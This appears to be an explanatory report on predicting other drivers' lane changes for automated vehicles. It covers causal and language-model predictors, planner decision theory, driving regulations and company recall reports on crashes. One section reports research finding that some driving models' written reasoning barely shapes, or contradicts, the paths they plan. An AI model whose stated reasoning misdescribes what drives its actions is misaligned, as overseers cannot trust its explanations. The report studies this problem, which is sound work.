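A prediction is easier to check if it comes with a reason. In *From Correlation to Causation in Lane Change Prediction for Automated Driving* (June 2026), Manzour, Kumar and colleagues built a model that arranges its features in a causal graph. The speeds of two cars determine how fast one approaches the other, which affects the time to collision, which may prompt a lane change. Experts ruled out implausible causal links, and the software learned the rest from data.

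The graph allows the software to change one feature and recalculate everything that depends on it. Suppose a car is 60 meters behind a truck and closing at 6 meters per second, so the time to collision is 10 seconds. Cutting the closing speed to 2 meters per second raises it to 30 seconds. If the probability of a left lane change then falls from 70% to 20%, the closing speed was an important reason for the prediction. (These probabilities are invented.)

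Average F1 scores were above 95% in the last three seconds before the car crossed the line, and the model anticipated some maneuvers seven to eight seconds ahead. Manzour and colleagues don't claim to have established real-world causes. An explanation can correctly describe how the model reached its prediction but be wrong about the driver's reasons. For example, drivers who close in fast may also be impatient, and slowing one of them down might not remove the wish to overtake.

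### Language models as predictors

*LC-LLM* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) treats lane-change prediction as a text-generation task. A program describes the scene in words, stating for example that a truck is 21 meters ahead and moving at 86.90 kilometers per hour. A version of the language model Llama 2 then generates text that lists notable features and gives a likely behavior, an intent and four future positions.

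Peng and colleagues fine-tuned the language model on 144,000 samples from highD. Before fine-tuning, its F1 score was 21%, worse than guessing at random among three equally common classes. Afterwards, its F1 score averaged 97.1% over the last four seconds before the lane change. For predictions made three to four seconds ahead, it scored 93.0%, against 79.0% for a transformer that the researchers rebuilt for comparison. That transformer may have been a weak baseline, since a different one reached 92.5% accuracy on highD at a four-second horizon, though on other test samples. The language model also took 26.7 seconds to process 32 scenes, so every lane change it predicted would have been over before it finished.

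The model gives convincing explanations, such as that the driver will overtake because the truck ahead is slow and the left lane is free. A program wrote the explanations that the model learned from, partly using what the driver did next. If a left lane change fitted neither of two standard patterns, the program called it an "irregular left lane change". Peng and colleagues compared 100 of the model's explanations with the program's and gave them an average score of 97.2 out of 100. This shows that the model learned to reproduce the program's explanations, but not that the slow truck affected the prediction.

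*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes a better test of faithfulness, which is whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do with related inputs. If the model attributes a left lane change to the slow truck, an observer would expect a different answer with the truck removed. The paper reports that language models' self-explanations help with such predictions. Driving models, however, have done less well on related tests.

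### Whether the written reasoning affects the path

*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) tested four models that write out their reasoning and then plan the automated vehicle's own path. The results therefore concern explanations of the vehicle's own driving, and LC-LLM might do better or worse.

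The researchers edited a model's reasoning, left the camera images unchanged and measured how far the path moved. They subtracted the effect of a paraphrase to exclude shifts caused by wording alone. The table gives the average shift in meters for three of the models on the same dataset, with the effect of blanking the cameras for comparison.

| Model | Reasoning deleted | Decision rewritten | Decision from another scene | Cameras blanked |
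|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.67 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 2.58 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0.01 | 0.64 | 0.48 | 3.28 |

AutoVLA's path depended more on whether text was present than on what it meant, while Alpamayo-1.5's path did change with the meaning. Manalu and colleagues call the connection between text and path weak because even the largest shift from a text edit was only a fifth of the effect of blanking the cameras. That is a demanding standard, since that edit moved the end of the path by about 2.1 meters, more than half the width of a lane.

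A second test gives stronger evidence of a mismatch between text and path. When Alpamayo-1.5 generated text describing a move to the left or right, its path ended on that side in only 71 of 155 scenes, no better than chance. AutoVLA's path matched its text in 187 of 202 scenes from another dataset. But AutoVLA also receives a driving instruction, which could determine both the text and the path, so the match doesn't prove that one caused the other.

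Two other studies suggest the same thing. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) found that removing written reasoning barely changed planning scores, while removing information about the route and the car's own motion lowered them sharply. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on which objects in a scene affected the vehicle and what would happen if something changed. The best model answered 70.6% of the questions correctly, and four did worse than chance. Models that answered better didn't plan better paths for the altered scenes, but with so few models, the study could only have detected a strong relationship.

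### Is an intent label still needed?

A system can drive without outputting a prediction of what other drivers intend. In *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving*, Vanhoucke describes EMMA, a Waymo research model that takes camera images, a route command and the car's own past motion, and outputs the points the car should drive through next. The network may represent another car's lane change internally, but it doesn't have to output it.

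An intent label makes failures easier to diagnose. Suppose an automated vehicle brakes too late for a car that cuts in. If its software gave the lane change a 4% probability one second beforehand, the prediction was probably at fault. If it gave 85%, engineers should look at the planner. From the automated vehicle's path alone, they can't easily tell these cases apart or rule out that the cameras missed the car. Labels also let them count missed maneuvers and false alarms on drives without incidents.

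Predicting an intent label can also make the predicted path more accurate. When Peng and colleagues trained their model on both tasks instead of on paths alone, its sideways error fell from 0.257 to 0.210 meters.

Real drivers do things that aren't on a fixed list of intents. A planner that receives only "keep", "left" or "right" also doesn't get other information the network had, such as signs of hesitation. Tesla's AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, makes a broader argument in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. He says Tesla gave up its explicit, modular design, even though it was much easier to debug, because "codifying human values was really difficult". That is a good reason not to write driving decisions by hand, but a weaker reason to leave out predictions about other drivers, because a network can learn those from data and output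 them alongside its path.

A reported intent helps engineers diagnose errors only if the driving depends on it. A network could produce an accurate intent label from one branch and a path from another that doesn't use the label, much as AutoVLA's path depended little on the meaning of its text. Engineers could check by raising the predicted probability of a cut-in and seeing whether the vehicle leaves more room.

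Waymo's *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025) describes a system that is trained end to end but also produces structured descriptions of objects and roads. *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny* (Jones, 2025) reports that the system uses both fast and slow AI components to predict what other road users will do. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's head of onboard software, told Axios that relying on a single end-to-end system introduces risks because even the best models hallucinate (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026). Waymo has a commercial interest in this view, since a shortcut to self-driving would help its rivals catch up.

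A diagram in *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026) lists "agent predictions" as an output next to "driving actions". The phrase "agent predictions" could mean paths, intent classes or both, and it doesn't specify whether the driving actions depend on the predictions.

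## How an intent error becomes risk in the planner

A wrong prediction about another driver does no harm until the planner acts on it. The same error can cause brief, needless braking or a collision, depending on how much room there is, how soon the software corrects it and how the planner uses the predicted probabilities.

### Four errors

In the earlier example, a car in the middle lane drifts toward the automated vehicle's lane. If the classifier outputs "keep" until the car has crossed the line, it has missed the maneuver. The planner then holds the automated vehicle's speed and reacts only when the car is already in front. A false alarm makes the planner brake or move over for a car that stays in its lane. The passengers feel a jolt, and the driver behind has to brake for no visible reason.

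The classifier can also predict the lane change correctly but too late. Many scores don't reflect this delay, because a prediction made half a second before the crossing counts toward recall as much as one made three seconds before.

A classifier has misplaced confidence when its probabilities are poorly calibrated, even if the class it ranks as most probable is right. A planner that receives a 1% probability of a cut-in when the real figure is 4% may leave too little room. Engineers can't detect this error from a single drive, because a car will sometimes cut in after a correct 1% prediction.

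### How small a probability should make the planner brake

Suppose the planner has two options, to brake or to hold its speed, and the probability of a dangerous cut-in is p. Braking for a car that stays in its lane costs C_false. Holding speed when the car cuts in costs C_miss. If the right choice costs nothing, the expected costs are:

expected cost of braking = (1 − p) × C_false

expected cost of holding speed = p × C_miss

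Braking is cheaper when:

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If a miss is 50 times as bad as a needless brake, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%. Acting on the more probable outcome would be right only if both errors were equally bad, because the threshold would then be 50%. In the first worked example of Bayes' rule, the drifting car's most probable class was "keep", but its 30% chance of changing lanes was about 15 times the 2% threshold.

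Errors at low probabilities therefore matter most. If the classifier outputs 90% when the true probability is 60%, the planner brakes either way. If it outputs 1% when the true probability is 4%, the planner holds its speed at an expected loss of 0.04 × 50 = 2, compared with only 0.96 for braking.

Taken literally, this rule would have an automated vehicle braking almost constantly, since an ordinary driver has roughly a 3% chance of changing lanes in any five seconds. Many of those lane changes are harmless, because they go the other way or leave plenty of room, and p should count only the dangerous ones. The planner also has gentler options than braking hard. Here are some invented costs for three actions:

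| Action | Car stays in its lane | Car cuts in |
|---|---|---|
| Hold speed | 0 | 50 |
| Ease off | 1 | 10 |
| Brake hard | 8 | 2 |

With these costs, the best action is to hold speed when the probability is below about 2.4%, ease off when it is between 2.4% and 47%, and brake hard when it is above 47%.

The cost ratio is debatable. A planner with a 2% threshold brakes even when a cut-in is only 2% likely, and at that probability 49 of every 50 brakings are needless. That is acceptable if needless braking only makes the ride less comfortable. But if one in 20 needless brakings led to a rear-end collision as bad as the one it was meant to prevent, C_false would rise from 1 to 3.5 and the threshold to about 6.5%.

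### What a delay costs

Suppose a car that is 8 meters per second slower cuts in 25 meters ahead and keeps its speed. The automated vehicle has to lose those 8 meters per second before the gap closes. If it starts braking after t seconds, it needs to brake at:

required braking = 8² / (2 × (25 − 8t)) = 64 / (2 × (25 − 8t))

| Delay | Remaining gap | Required braking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 21 m | 1.5 m/s² |
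| 1.5 s | 13 m | 2.5 m/s² |
| 2.5 s | 5 m | 6.4 m/s² |

The first extra second adds about 1 meter per second squared to the required deceleration, and the next adds about 4. If the vehicle can brake at most at 8 meters per second squared, it can no longer avoid the collision after about 2.6 seconds.

The same delay in the classifier can therefore be trivial or serious. In an earlier example, a steadier Bayesian filter took 0.4 seconds longer to recognize a lane change. Those 0.4 seconds raise the required braking from 1.5 to 1.8 meters per second squared if they follow a delay of 0.5 seconds, but from 3.9 to 6.4 if they follow a delay of 2.1 seconds.

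### One driver model brakes late and another too early

UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping on highways, includes two mathematical models of a "competent and careful" driver. Regulators can use them to judge whether a human could have prevented a collision. Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, tested both models on 38 real near-crashes in which another car cut in. They replaced the human driver's braking in each recording with each model's and compared the results.

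The first model does not respond to the other car until that car is more than 0.375 meters from the center of its lane. The model then takes 1.15 seconds to react, and brakes only if the time to collision is below two seconds. This reaction time is short enough for a slow lane change. A car 1.8 meters wide in a 3.6-meter lane, moving sideways at 0.3 meters per second, reaches the line 1.75 seconds after passing the 0.375-meter threshold, so the model can brake before the car crosses. At 1 meter per second, the car reaches the line after about half a second, and the model can't brake until about 0.6 seconds after that.

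The first model reacted in 34 of the recorded events. It braked later than the human driver in 27 of them, and its median delay across all 34 was 0.5 seconds. It crashed in three events where the human driver had not, and in all three the other car was moving sideways quickly.

The second model predicts both cars' paths and brakes in proportion to the danger. It never crashed, but it braked before the human in 28 of 38 events, with a median lead of 0.7 seconds, and in five events it braked more than two seconds earlier. Once it braked for a car two lanes away. Olleja and colleagues also cite a test on everyday traffic from highD, in which this model often reacted to cars that never crossed the line.

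Near-crashes by definition end without a collision, which favors the human drivers in this comparison. The effect is probably small, since only three of the 685 events the researchers sampled from were crashes. The models also show a tradeoff that any planner faces. A fixed position threshold and reaction time avoid many false alarms but recognize fast lane changes late. Path prediction recognizes them early but also reacts to harmless drifting. Olleja and colleagues suggest adding a measure of urgency, such as the other car's lateral speed.

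### Acting on one intent or weighing them all

The simplest planner takes the most probable intent and plans as if it were certain. Mustafa, Jarne Ornia and colleagues (2024) warn in *RACP* that ignoring every other intent in this way can produce an overconfident plan and a collision. Flickering predictions are also a problem, because the plan can change each time the most probable intent does.

A planner that minimizes expected cost uses the whole posterior, as in the table of three actions. But a simple version of this calculation leaves out the information the planner could gain by waiting. Suppose the chance of a cut-in is 10%, a needless brake costs 1 and a collision costs 50. Braking now has an expected cost of 0.9. If the planner waits half a second and the car's motion then reveals the driver's intent, it has to brake only for the 10% of cars that cut in. Braking later is harsher,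 so suppose it costs 3. Waiting then has a lower expected cost of 0.3.

Now suppose that half of all cut-ins give no sign within that half second and end in a collision. The expected cost of waiting becomes:

0.10 × (0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 50) = 2.65

Braking now is better, although the probability of a cut-in hasn't changed.

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a mathematical description of a decision problem in which part of the situation is hidden. A planner that solves it considers how each action would change the traffic and what the vehicle would observe afterwards. It may slow down slightly just to see whether the other driver takes the gap. The survey *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Robotics* (2022) describes an intersection system that used a hidden Markov model to find each driver's most likely intention. The system couldn't choose actions to gather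 information, so it did poorly when it needed to reduce its uncertainty before moving.

Exact solutions are infeasible to compute for realistic traffic, so researchers use approximations. One of them, QMDP, weighs all the possibilities now but assumes that all hidden information will be known after the next step. In the example, it would calculate a cost of 0.3 for waiting in both cases, and would wait when it should brake.

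### A comparison in simulated freeway traffic

In *Improving Automated Driving through Planning with Human Internal States*, Sunberg and Kochenderfer (2020) compared several of these approaches. In their simulation, an automated car had to move from the rightmost to the leftmost lane of a four-lane freeway within one kilometer. The other drivers ranged from timid to aggressive. The planner knew exactly where the other cars were and how fast they were moving, but it didn't know each driver's style, which affects whether the driver will brake, make room or change lanes.

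The simulation ruled out collisions by design. A run counted as unsafe if any vehicle braked harder than 4 meters per second squared or slowed below 15 meters per second. Sunberg and Kochenderfer varied the weight each planner gave to safety and ran 5,000 simulations for each setting.

| Planner | How it treats other drivers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Assume-normal | All drivers have the same average style | Often reached the lane, but with many unsafe runs |
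| Mean-state | Estimates each driver's style and treats the estimate as certain | Usually better, but still overconfident |
| QMDP | Weighs all likely styles, but assumes they become known after one step | Better than mean-state |
| POMCPOW, an approximate POMDP solver | Keeps the uncertainty in later steps of the plan | As good as QMDP or better |
| Naive | Treats each driver's style as a new random draw at every step | Safe, but never reached the lane in more than 80% of runs |

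POMCPOW typically halved the rate of unsafe runs or raised the success rate by 50% compared with the assume-normal and naive planners. Its advantage over QMDP was clear when drivers' traits, such as preferred speed and following distance, were unrelated. When one level of aggressiveness determined every trait, the planner could infer a driver's style from a few observations, and the mean-state planner did nearly as well as the others.

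If intent is easy to infer from what the sensors measure, a simple planner may be enough, and a POMDP is most useful when intent remains uncertain after observation. But the simulated drivers followed the same behavior formulas that the planners used to predict them. Although Sunberg and Kochenderfer found that performance didn't drop drastically when the planners made wrong assumptions about how traits were related, real drivers can depart from the formulas altogether.

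### A shared first move with several branches

Contingency planning prepares a separate plan for each intent, and makes all the plans begin with the same few seconds of driving. The shared part has to be safe whatever the other driver does. Mustafa and colleagues write the problem as:

total cost = cost of shared part + sum over intents of P(intent) × cost of the plan for that intent

In the 25-meter example, suppose the planner predicts that the other driver's intent will be clear in two seconds. If the automated vehicle holds its speed until then and the other car cuts in, it has to brake at 3.6 meters per second squared. If it instead slows at 1 meter per second squared for those two seconds, the gap is 11 meters and the closing speed is 6 meters per second, so it has to brake at 1.6 meters per second squared. If the other car stays in its lane, the automated vehicle has slowed by 2 meters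 per second, whereas it would have slowed by 8 if the planner had treated the cut-in as certain and matched the other car's speed.

The method depends on when the branches separate. If the planner assumes the intent will be clear after two seconds and it isn't, the vehicle may follow the wrong branch into a collision. Mustafa and colleagues also think the probabilities from prediction models are usually poor, and warn that relying on them entirely could cause collisions. Their planner uses Bayes' rule to update the probabilities with each new observation, and adds a separate measure of collision risk.

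Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles*, distinguish planners that keep several branches open from reactive ones that follow their normal plan until they detect a cut-in. They argue that the planner should keep both branches, whatever the probability of each, while the other driver's behavior is unresolved. They give the example of treating the behavior as resolved once one outcome has a probability above 95%, and note that any later response then depends on how well the prediction is calibrated.

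A single 95% limit seems too low for dropping the cut-in branch. At 95% for "no cut-in", up to 5% of such cars still cut in, which is more than twice the 2% that justified braking earlier. By that standard, the planner should keep preparing for a cut-in until the probability of "no cut-in" is at least 98%. If the classifier is overconfident and its 98% is really 94%, the planner drops the branch even though 6% of the cars will cut in.

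Planners can also give extra weight to bad outcomes. *Interactive multi-modal motion planning with Branch Model Predictive Control* (Chen, Rosolia and colleagues, 2021) uses conditional value at risk, the average cost of the worst outcomes. Suppose a plan has a 4% chance of a collision that costs 50 and otherwise costs nothing. Its expected cost is 2, but the average over the worst 10% of outcomes is 0.04 × 50 / 0.10 = 20. By changing that percentage, engineers can set the planner anywhere between minimizing expected cost and guarding against the worst case. Chen and colleagues tested this in simulated overtaking and merging and report a balance between safety and performance.

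The measured benefit of better branches can be small. *CoPlanner* (2025) compares three ways of generating them on nuPlan, a benchmark that simulates traffic from recorded drives. The overall score rose from 92.89 with ordinary sampling to 93.13 with the paper's own method. The collision score was 98.26 for both, while the comfort score rose from 91.68 to 94.28, so on this benchmark the better branches mostly made the ride smoother. Most of the recorded situations are probably not dangerous enough to show an effect on collisions.

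### Distance rules that do without intent

A planner could also avoid relying on intent predictions by always keeping enough distance. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) proposes, defines a safe distance for following another car. It assumes that the car in front suddenly brakes as hard as it can, while the car behind first accelerates throughout its response time and then brakes at a guaranteed minimum rate:

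safe distance = v_r × ρ + ½ × a × ρ² + (v_r + a × ρ)² / (2 × b_rear) − v_f² / (2 × b_front)

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the response time, a is the rear car's maximum acceleration, b_rear is the rear car's minimum braking and b_front is the front car's maximum braking. If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero. When the actual distance falls below the safe distance, the rear car must brake at b_rear or harder after the response time, until the distance is safe again. The paper proves that a car following this rule will never hit the car ahead on a single-lane road where nobody reverses.

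Suppose both cars travel at 30 meters per second, the response time is half a second, and a, b_rear and b_front are 2, 4 and 8 meters per second squared. The safe distance is 79 meters. If the rear car's guaranteed braking is 6 instead of 4, the distance falls to 39 meters. The proof holds in both cases, but the 79-meter gap would be hard to maintain in busy traffic because other drivers would keep moving into it. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the method, notes that the values depend on traffic law, regional customs and the vehicle.

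According to *Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles* (2020), RSS removes the need to estimate intentions because it considers the worst case. This holds for a car already ahead in the same lane, but the 2017 RSS paper rejects the extreme worst case for cars in neighboring lanes. A car in the middle lane of a busy highway can't stop the cars around it from hitting it, and forbidding that situation "amounts to staying in the parking lot". RSS instead makes reasonable assumptions about other drivers, including that they won't cut in recklessly.

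RSS guarantees that the automated vehicle won't be to blame for a collision, but another driver can still cause one by cutting in recklessly. A separate RSS rule requires a car to avoid an accident if it can do so without causing another. Predicting a cut-in early can make that possible.

### What regulators require when a car cuts in

UNECE, the UN's Economic Commission for Europe, sets a narrower limit in Regulation 157. An automated vehicle must avoid a collision with a slower car that cuts in and keeps its speed if the time to collision exceeds:

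closing speed / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

The automated vehicle measures the time to collision when the other car's front wheel is 0.3 meters over the line. The rule applies only if the other car's sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand. At a closing speed of 8 meters per second, the limit is 1.02 seconds, or a gap of about 8 meters. The automated vehicle can meet the rule by braking at 6 meters per second squared shortly after the other car enters its lane, so it doesn't have to anticipate the lane change.

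The EU's rules for fully automated vehicles, published on EUR-Lex, use a similar formula with a slightly shorter reaction time. They assume that a vehicle with standing or unbelted passengers brakes at only 2.4 meters per second squared when a car cuts in. At the same closing speed, such a vehicle must avoid the collision only if the gap is more than about 15 meters, compared with about 7 meters for other vehicles. A shuttle bus can't safely brake hard to make up for recognizing a cut-in late, so it has more to gain from anticipating one.

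Regulation 157 comes closer to requiring intent classification when the automated vehicle itself changes lanes. The automated vehicle must then assess whether another vehicle might move into the same lane, using cues such as that vehicle's turn signal, its motion and the surrounding traffic. If the system can't detect turn signals in part of the area around it, it generally may not start a lane change while another vehicle is in that part.

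In June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global regulations for automated driving systems. They require an automated vehicle to perform at least as well as a competent human driver (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). According to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, the drafts rely more on manufacturers' safety cases and on monitoring in traffic than on strict pass/fail tests. This gives manufacturers more freedom in how they handle uncertain intent, but someone still has to decide what a competent driver would have done, and the two driver models in Regulation 157 led to very different answers.

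### When caution causes problems

A planner that guards against every physically possible motion may find no acceptable path in dense traffic. Mustafa and colleagues call this the "frozen robot" problem. Even when it finds a path, the planner brakes early for unlikely dangers, which is uncomfortable for passengers and confusing for other drivers.

The RSS paper describes a rule that lets a vehicle change lanes only when the gap is so large that nobody else has to adjust their speed. The rule sounds careful, but the paper argues that in most societies a vehicle that followed it would block traffic.

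Giving more weight to safety can also make a planner less safe, as it did in some of Sunberg and Kochenderfer's simulations. They attribute this to the planner driving more conservatively and taking longer to reach its lane, which exposed it to more situations that its inaccurate model of other drivers couldn't predict. Hard brakes per kilometer fell, but the car drove more kilometers in traffic.

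### When the automated vehicle changes the other driver's intent

All the calculations so far assume that the probability of a cut-in stays the same whatever the planner does. But a driver who wants to change lanes watches the gap, which the automated vehicle controls. In the model that Zheng and colleagues use, the probability that another driver commits to a cut-in can depend on the automated vehicle's position and speed.

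Suppose 10% of drivers cut in if the automated vehicle holds its speed. Using the costs in the table of three actions, holding speed then has an expected cost of 5. If the planner assumes that 10% would also cut in when the vehicle eases off, it calculates an expected cost of 1.9 for easing off. But easing off opens the gap, which can lead more drivers to cut in. If 30% do, the expected cost of easing off is actually 3.7, and if more than 44% do, it is higher than the expected cost of holding speed.

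A classifier trained on recorded traffic can't supply these separate probabilities unless its input includes what the automated vehicle is about to do. The vehicle's influence on the other driver also distorts the record of errors. If the vehicle slows down and the other driver moves into the gap this opens, the prediction counts as correct, although the braking may have caused the lane change. If the vehicle speeds up and closes the gap, the other driver stays in lane and a correct prediction looks like a false alarm.

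*Interaction and Decision Making-aware Motion Planning using Branch Model Predictive Control* (Oliveira, Nair and Wahlberg, 2023) describes a planner that includes the human driver's reactions in a branching plan. In simulation, the planner could make assertive maneuvers that convey the automated vehicle's intent to the other driver. This is a sensible remedy for excessive caution, since human drivers also negotiate by edging forward or closing a gap. But it is risky when the plan depends on the other driver yielding, because that driver has to notice the maneuver, and a distracted driver is one of the cases that intent classifiers handle worst.

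### Reactive and predictive driving in CARLA

*Decision Making and Ride Comfort Evaluation Based on Lane-Change Prediction* (Manzour, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tests what intent prediction adds to a planner. It uses the driving simulator CARLA and a different predictor from the causal model described earlier. In the simulation, a car in the right lane catches up with a slower one and merges into the automated vehicle's lane, leaving little room.

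The reactive version of the planner ignores the merging car until it enters the lane. The predictive versions assign the car to its predicted lane before it starts to move over. They then add up 1 / (time to collision) for the relevant vehicles in each lane and choose the available lane with the lowest total. As a result, the automated vehicle brakes early on a two-lane road and changes lanes on a three-lane road.

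In this scenario, the predictor recognized the lane change about 2.5 seconds before the car crossed the line. The table covers the three seconds before the reactive vehicle's collision. The discomfort figure is an estimate based on acceleration, weighted for people's sensitivity to different vibrations.

| | Reactive | Early braking | Lane change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | Yes | No | No |
| Response begins before the time of the reactive collision | 0.97 s | about 3.5 s | about 3.5 s |
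| Peak braking | 6.4 m/s² | 4.4 m/s² | 0.6 m/s² |
| Estimated discomfort | 1.52 m/s² | 1.42 m/s² | 0.53 m/s² |

The extra 2.5 seconds prevented the collision, but early braking made the ride only slightly more comfortable. Changing lanes was much smoother, although it required an empty lane that the other two versions didn't have.

The evidence is limited because Manzour and colleagues ran each version three times in one kind of scenario, and the figures come from one representative run of each. The reactive planner is also a weak baseline. In the near-crashes that Olleja and colleagues studied, 63% of human drivers braked while the other car was still entirely in its own lane, whereas this planner always waited until the other car had entered the automated vehicle's lane.

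The scenario also always ends in a lane change, so the predictive planner could not raise a false alarm. A planner that braked for every car closing in on a slower one would have avoided the collision just as well, without classifying anyone's intent. To test whether prediction helps, researchers would have to include drivers who stay behind the slow car or drift and return, and count how often the automated vehicle brakes for them.

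## Crashes in which another driver's intent was misjudged

Companies that run automated vehicles have described several collisions that followed a wrong prediction about another vehicle. Most of the details come from recall reports, which the companies write themselves. In the US, a company that finds a safety defect in its vehicles or their equipment, which includes driving software, must report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

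### A speeding car in a turn lane

On June 3, 2022, a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco began an unprotected left turn, which means turning across oncoming traffic without a green arrow. An oncoming car was doing about 40 miles per hour in a lane for right turns and buses, where the limit was 25. Cruise described what followed in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072* (2022):

1. The software predicted that the oncoming car would turn right, into the Cruise car's path.
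2. The Cruise car braked hard in the middle of its turn to avoid a front-end collision.
3. The other driver suddenly left the turn lane and went straight.
4. The oncoming car hit the right side of the Cruise car, near the rear.

Cruise responded by disabling unprotected left turns across its fleet and shrinking the area where its cars operated. On July 6 it released software that it said made better predictions in conditions like these, then gradually brought the turns back.

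Cruise told NHTSA that the other car's position in the turn lane reasonably indicated a right turn. The lane was strong evidence of a turn, but the car's speed was evidence against one. At 40 miles per hour, or about 18 meters per second, it was going more than three times the comfortable speed for a bend with a 10-meter radius. Slowing to that speed takes about 37 meters of firm braking, or 18 meters of very hard braking. If the car was closer to the turn than that and still doing 40, it was very unlikely to turn. Cruise didn't publish how far the car was from the turn or whether it was braking, so outsiders can't tell how much less weight the software should have given to the car's lane.

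According to Cruise, the police report found the other vehicle to be the "party at most fault" because it was speeding in a right-turn-only lane. But Cruise also conceded that its software may not have correctly predicted the other car's sudden change of path, or reacted to it sufficiently.

Cruise also said that the software had to decide between two risks and chose the one with less potential for a serious collision, which is plausible. Suppose a front-end collision is twice as bad as a hit near the rear, and the only options are to brake or to continue. Braking then has the lower expected harm whenever the chance of a right turn is above one third, so it could have been the right choice even if the prediction of a turn was quite uncertain. But Cruise also reported that the updated software would have taken a different path and avoided the collision. If so, there was a third option, which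 the old software either didn't evaluate or rejected because of the wrong prediction.

Cruise counted one such incident in more than 123,560 driverless unprotected left turns. With only one event, the true rate is very uncertain, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about one in 5 million to one in 22,000. This rate also differs from the error rate of the software's predictions, because few of those turns can have involved a speeding car in a turn lane, and the count probably leaves out wrong predictions that didn't lead to a collision.

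Cruise described its filing as voluntary. Its *Equipment Recall Report* (2022), attached to the form, adds that NHTSA suggested the filing as the way to inform the public, and that Cruise agreed "in deference to the agency's position". Without that suggestion, the public might never have learned what the software predicted.

### A car coming out of a driveway

On April 8, 2025, an empty Zoox robotaxi in Las Vegas hit a passenger car that had approached its lane from the side. *Zoox issues software recall following Las Vegas incident* (James, 2025) quotes the company's account, in which the robotaxi predicted that the car would keep going. The robotaxi slowed down and steered right, presumably to pass behind the car, but the car stopped in the shoulder lane to let it pass. The robotaxi braked hard but couldn't avoid the collision. Nobody was hurt, and both vehicles had minor damage.

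In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025), Zoox blamed "an inaccurately confident prediction" by its software. When a vehicle edged out of a driveway toward the robotaxi's lane, the software could predict too confidently that the vehicle would keep moving, and plan a path that left no time to respond if it stopped.

The robotaxi wrongly predicted that the other car would leave the shoulder lane. This error probably caused the collision, because the robotaxi steered toward the car, which stayed in that lane. Slowing down without steering would have been a better first move, since it suited both possibilities, whether the other car left the lane or stayed in it.

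Zoox's phrase "inaccurately confident" suggests that the prediction was poorly calibrated, but one crash can't establish that. Suppose the software gave a 95% probability that the car would pull out. If 95% of such cars do, the prediction was well calibrated and the planner should have prepared for the 5% that stop. If only 60% do, the error was in the prediction. Zoox published neither the probability nor how often such cars stop.

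Zoox reported that the problem occurred only above 40 miles per hour, which it had confirmed with simulation and analysis. It didn't explain why, but the likeliest reason is that stopping distance grows quickly with speed. In the table, the robotaxi is 36 meters away when it becomes clear that the other car has stopped. It takes half a second to respond and then brakes at 6 meters per second squared. (These figures are invented.)

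| Speed | Distance needed to stop | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 30 mph | 22 m | Stops with 14 m to spare |
| 40 mph | 36 m | Just stops in time |
| 45 mph | 44 m | Hits the car at about 22 mph |

With these figures, the same wrong prediction is harmless at 30 miles per hour but causes a crash at 45. The robotaxi also has to start responding earlier at the higher speed, 2.2 seconds before it would reach the car instead of 1.6. At 30 miles per hour, it can observe a creeping car for about half a second longer, which may be enough to tell whether the car is going to stop.

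Zoox's description would also fit a prediction model that was overconfident only at higher speeds, perhaps because it was trained on fewer examples from fast roads. Zoox said only that a software update addressed the issue, which doesn't show which explanation is right. The company paused all driverless operations after the crash and resumed them two days later in areas with maximum speeds below 40 mph. By April 17, every affected vehicle on public roads had the new software. The recall covered 270 vehicles.

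Zoox's two accounts also differ on how the other car was moving. In the statement James quotes, the car was "quickly approaching" the lane, while the recall report describes a vehicle that moves out little by little. The recall report may be describing the general defect, and the statement this particular car. The difference still matters, because a fast approach is good reason to expect the car to continue, whereas creeping is ambiguous and calls for a less confident prediction.

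Unnecessary braking can also injure people. According to a Reuters report by Shepardson, NHTSA opened an investigation of Zoox in May 2024 after two of its vehicles braked unexpectedly and motorcyclists ran into them from behind. Both crashes injured the riders. The investigation closed in April 2025, after Zoox recalled the software. The Reuters report doesn't link the braking to a prediction about another driver, but wrongly predicting that a driver will cut in could have the same result.

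### A bus that didn't yield

A test car from Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, crashed on February 14, 2016, after a misjudgment about whether another driver would yield. CBS News' *DMV* summarizes the accident report Google filed with California's Department of Motor Vehicles. The car, a Lexus, was trying to get around sandbags in Mountain View when its left front struck the right side of a city bus. The car was moving at 2 miles per hour and the bus at 15, and nobody was injured. The crash appears to have been the first that one of the project's cars caused during testing, according to *Google self-driving car 'collided' with bus* (Valvur, 2016).

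In a statement quoted in Vision Systems Design's *Google self-driving car collides with bus in minor accident*, Google called the crash a "classic example of the negotiation" that is part of normal driving. Google accepted some responsibility because there would have been no collision if its car hadn't moved. The local transit authority said the bus driver wasn't at fault, and an independent claims adjuster had yet to determine liability.

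According to Lincoln Daily News, Google told reporters after the crash that its cars would now better understand that buses and other large vehicles are less likely to yield. Before the crash, then, the software had probably treated the bus as about as likely to yield as a car.

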